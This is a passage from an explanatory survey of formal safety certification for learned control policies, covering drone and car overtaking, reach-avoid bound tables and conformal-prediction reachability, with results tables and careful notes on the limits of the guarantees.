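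In one example, a racing drone had to overtake another on the way through a gate. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In the second example, a car overtook another car while avoiding oncoming traffic. The table shows how often the learned policy succeeded in simulation under random disturbances.

| Starts drawn from | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| The set with positive learned value | 88.9% | 99.2% |
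| The set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

Other learned policies succeeded from the certified starts 96.7% to 99.5% of the time in the drone race and 88.5% to 94.5% of the time on the highway. Their failures are consistent with the certificate, which proves only that a particular list of actions works. Even for the policy that proposed the list, the 100% success rate is a test result rather than a guarantee, because that policy can react to disturbances and depart from the list.

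Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. They report that the drone overtook its rival from all 50, excluding a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or to natural light disturbing the motion-capture system. The certificate assumes simple dynamics in which the controller sets the acceleration directly, and it assumes that the Lipschitz constants and the disturbance bound are correct. It doesn't cover battery or sensor failures, so the excluded crashes don't refute the theorem, but a user of the drone would still count them as failures.

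### Bounds that also prove failure

Tabbara and colleagues use lower and upper tables to certify safety and failure on the avoid task, and these tables also work for reach-avoid. With a discount, both reach-avoid tables are valid after every update, so the computation can stop at any time. If the tables leave a cell undecided, the program splits the cell in two and tries again.

In a reach-avoid test with the steering car, the lower table certified success in 983,988 of 1,728,000 cells, and the upper table certified failure in 458,296. Simulations of the computed policy, started from a random state in each successful cell, all reached the target safely within the predicted time. For each failing cell, simulations covered every possible action sequence from its eight corners and from one random state inside it, and all became unsafe within the predicted time without reaching the target first.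 This exhaustive check was possible because the car had only three steering actions and the runs ended at the first failure of the predicted size.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. The next table shows how much of the state space the method classified as success or failure on a laptop with 18 GB of memory.

| System | State variables | Share classified | Time |
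|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 5 minutes |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 22 minutes |
| Point mass in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 32 minutes |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 1 minute |

The last computation was short because the next round of splitting exceeded the available memory. By contrast, Li and colleagues' methods handled 12 state variables, but they certify only neighbourhoods of chosen starts and can't prove that a start is hopeless.

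A positive lower entry proves that a safe sequence exists and that the policy read from the table is safe. These proofs require a known deterministic model and valid Lipschitz constants. The proofs of failure in the experiments apply only to the listed actions, so a car that could steer at intermediate rates might still succeed. Tabbara and colleagues describe a more cautious upper table for continuous actions. All the guarantees apply only at the sampling times. The steering car moved 0.3 length units between samples, and the method doesn't check whether it hits an obstacle between samples.

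### When the model is unknown

If we don't know the dynamics, we can estimate how wrong a learned model is and allow for that error. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into bounds on future ones. They train a model of the dynamics, compare its predictions with 1,000 further trajectories, and choose error bounds large enough to cover a whole new trajectory with 90% probability. They then test whether every state within those bounds is safe.

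Suppose N new random starts are available and a fraction p of them passes this test. For a chosen δ, their theorem says that the policy stays safe over the chosen number of steps with probability at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × 0.9 × (1 − δ).

At the values used, N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula certifies a safety probability of only about 83% even if every sampled start passes. Most of the shortfall from 100% arises because the error bounds cover only 90% of trajectories. Covering more would require wider bounds, and fewer starts might then pass.

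On CartPole, their policies had strong guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the competing policies had useful guarantees beyond 20. In two drone tasks, some competing policies did about as well on certified safety, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still.

This method doesn't need a correct formula for the dynamics, but it does need calibration data that represent the system as it will run. Error bounds calibrated on dry roads would be misleading on wet ones. The theorem also assumes that the bounds have 90% coverage from each fixed start, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts. Errors from difficult starts could therefore exceed the bounds more than 10% of the time. The result is also a probability over random starts, so it can't certify the particular start the car is about to drive from.
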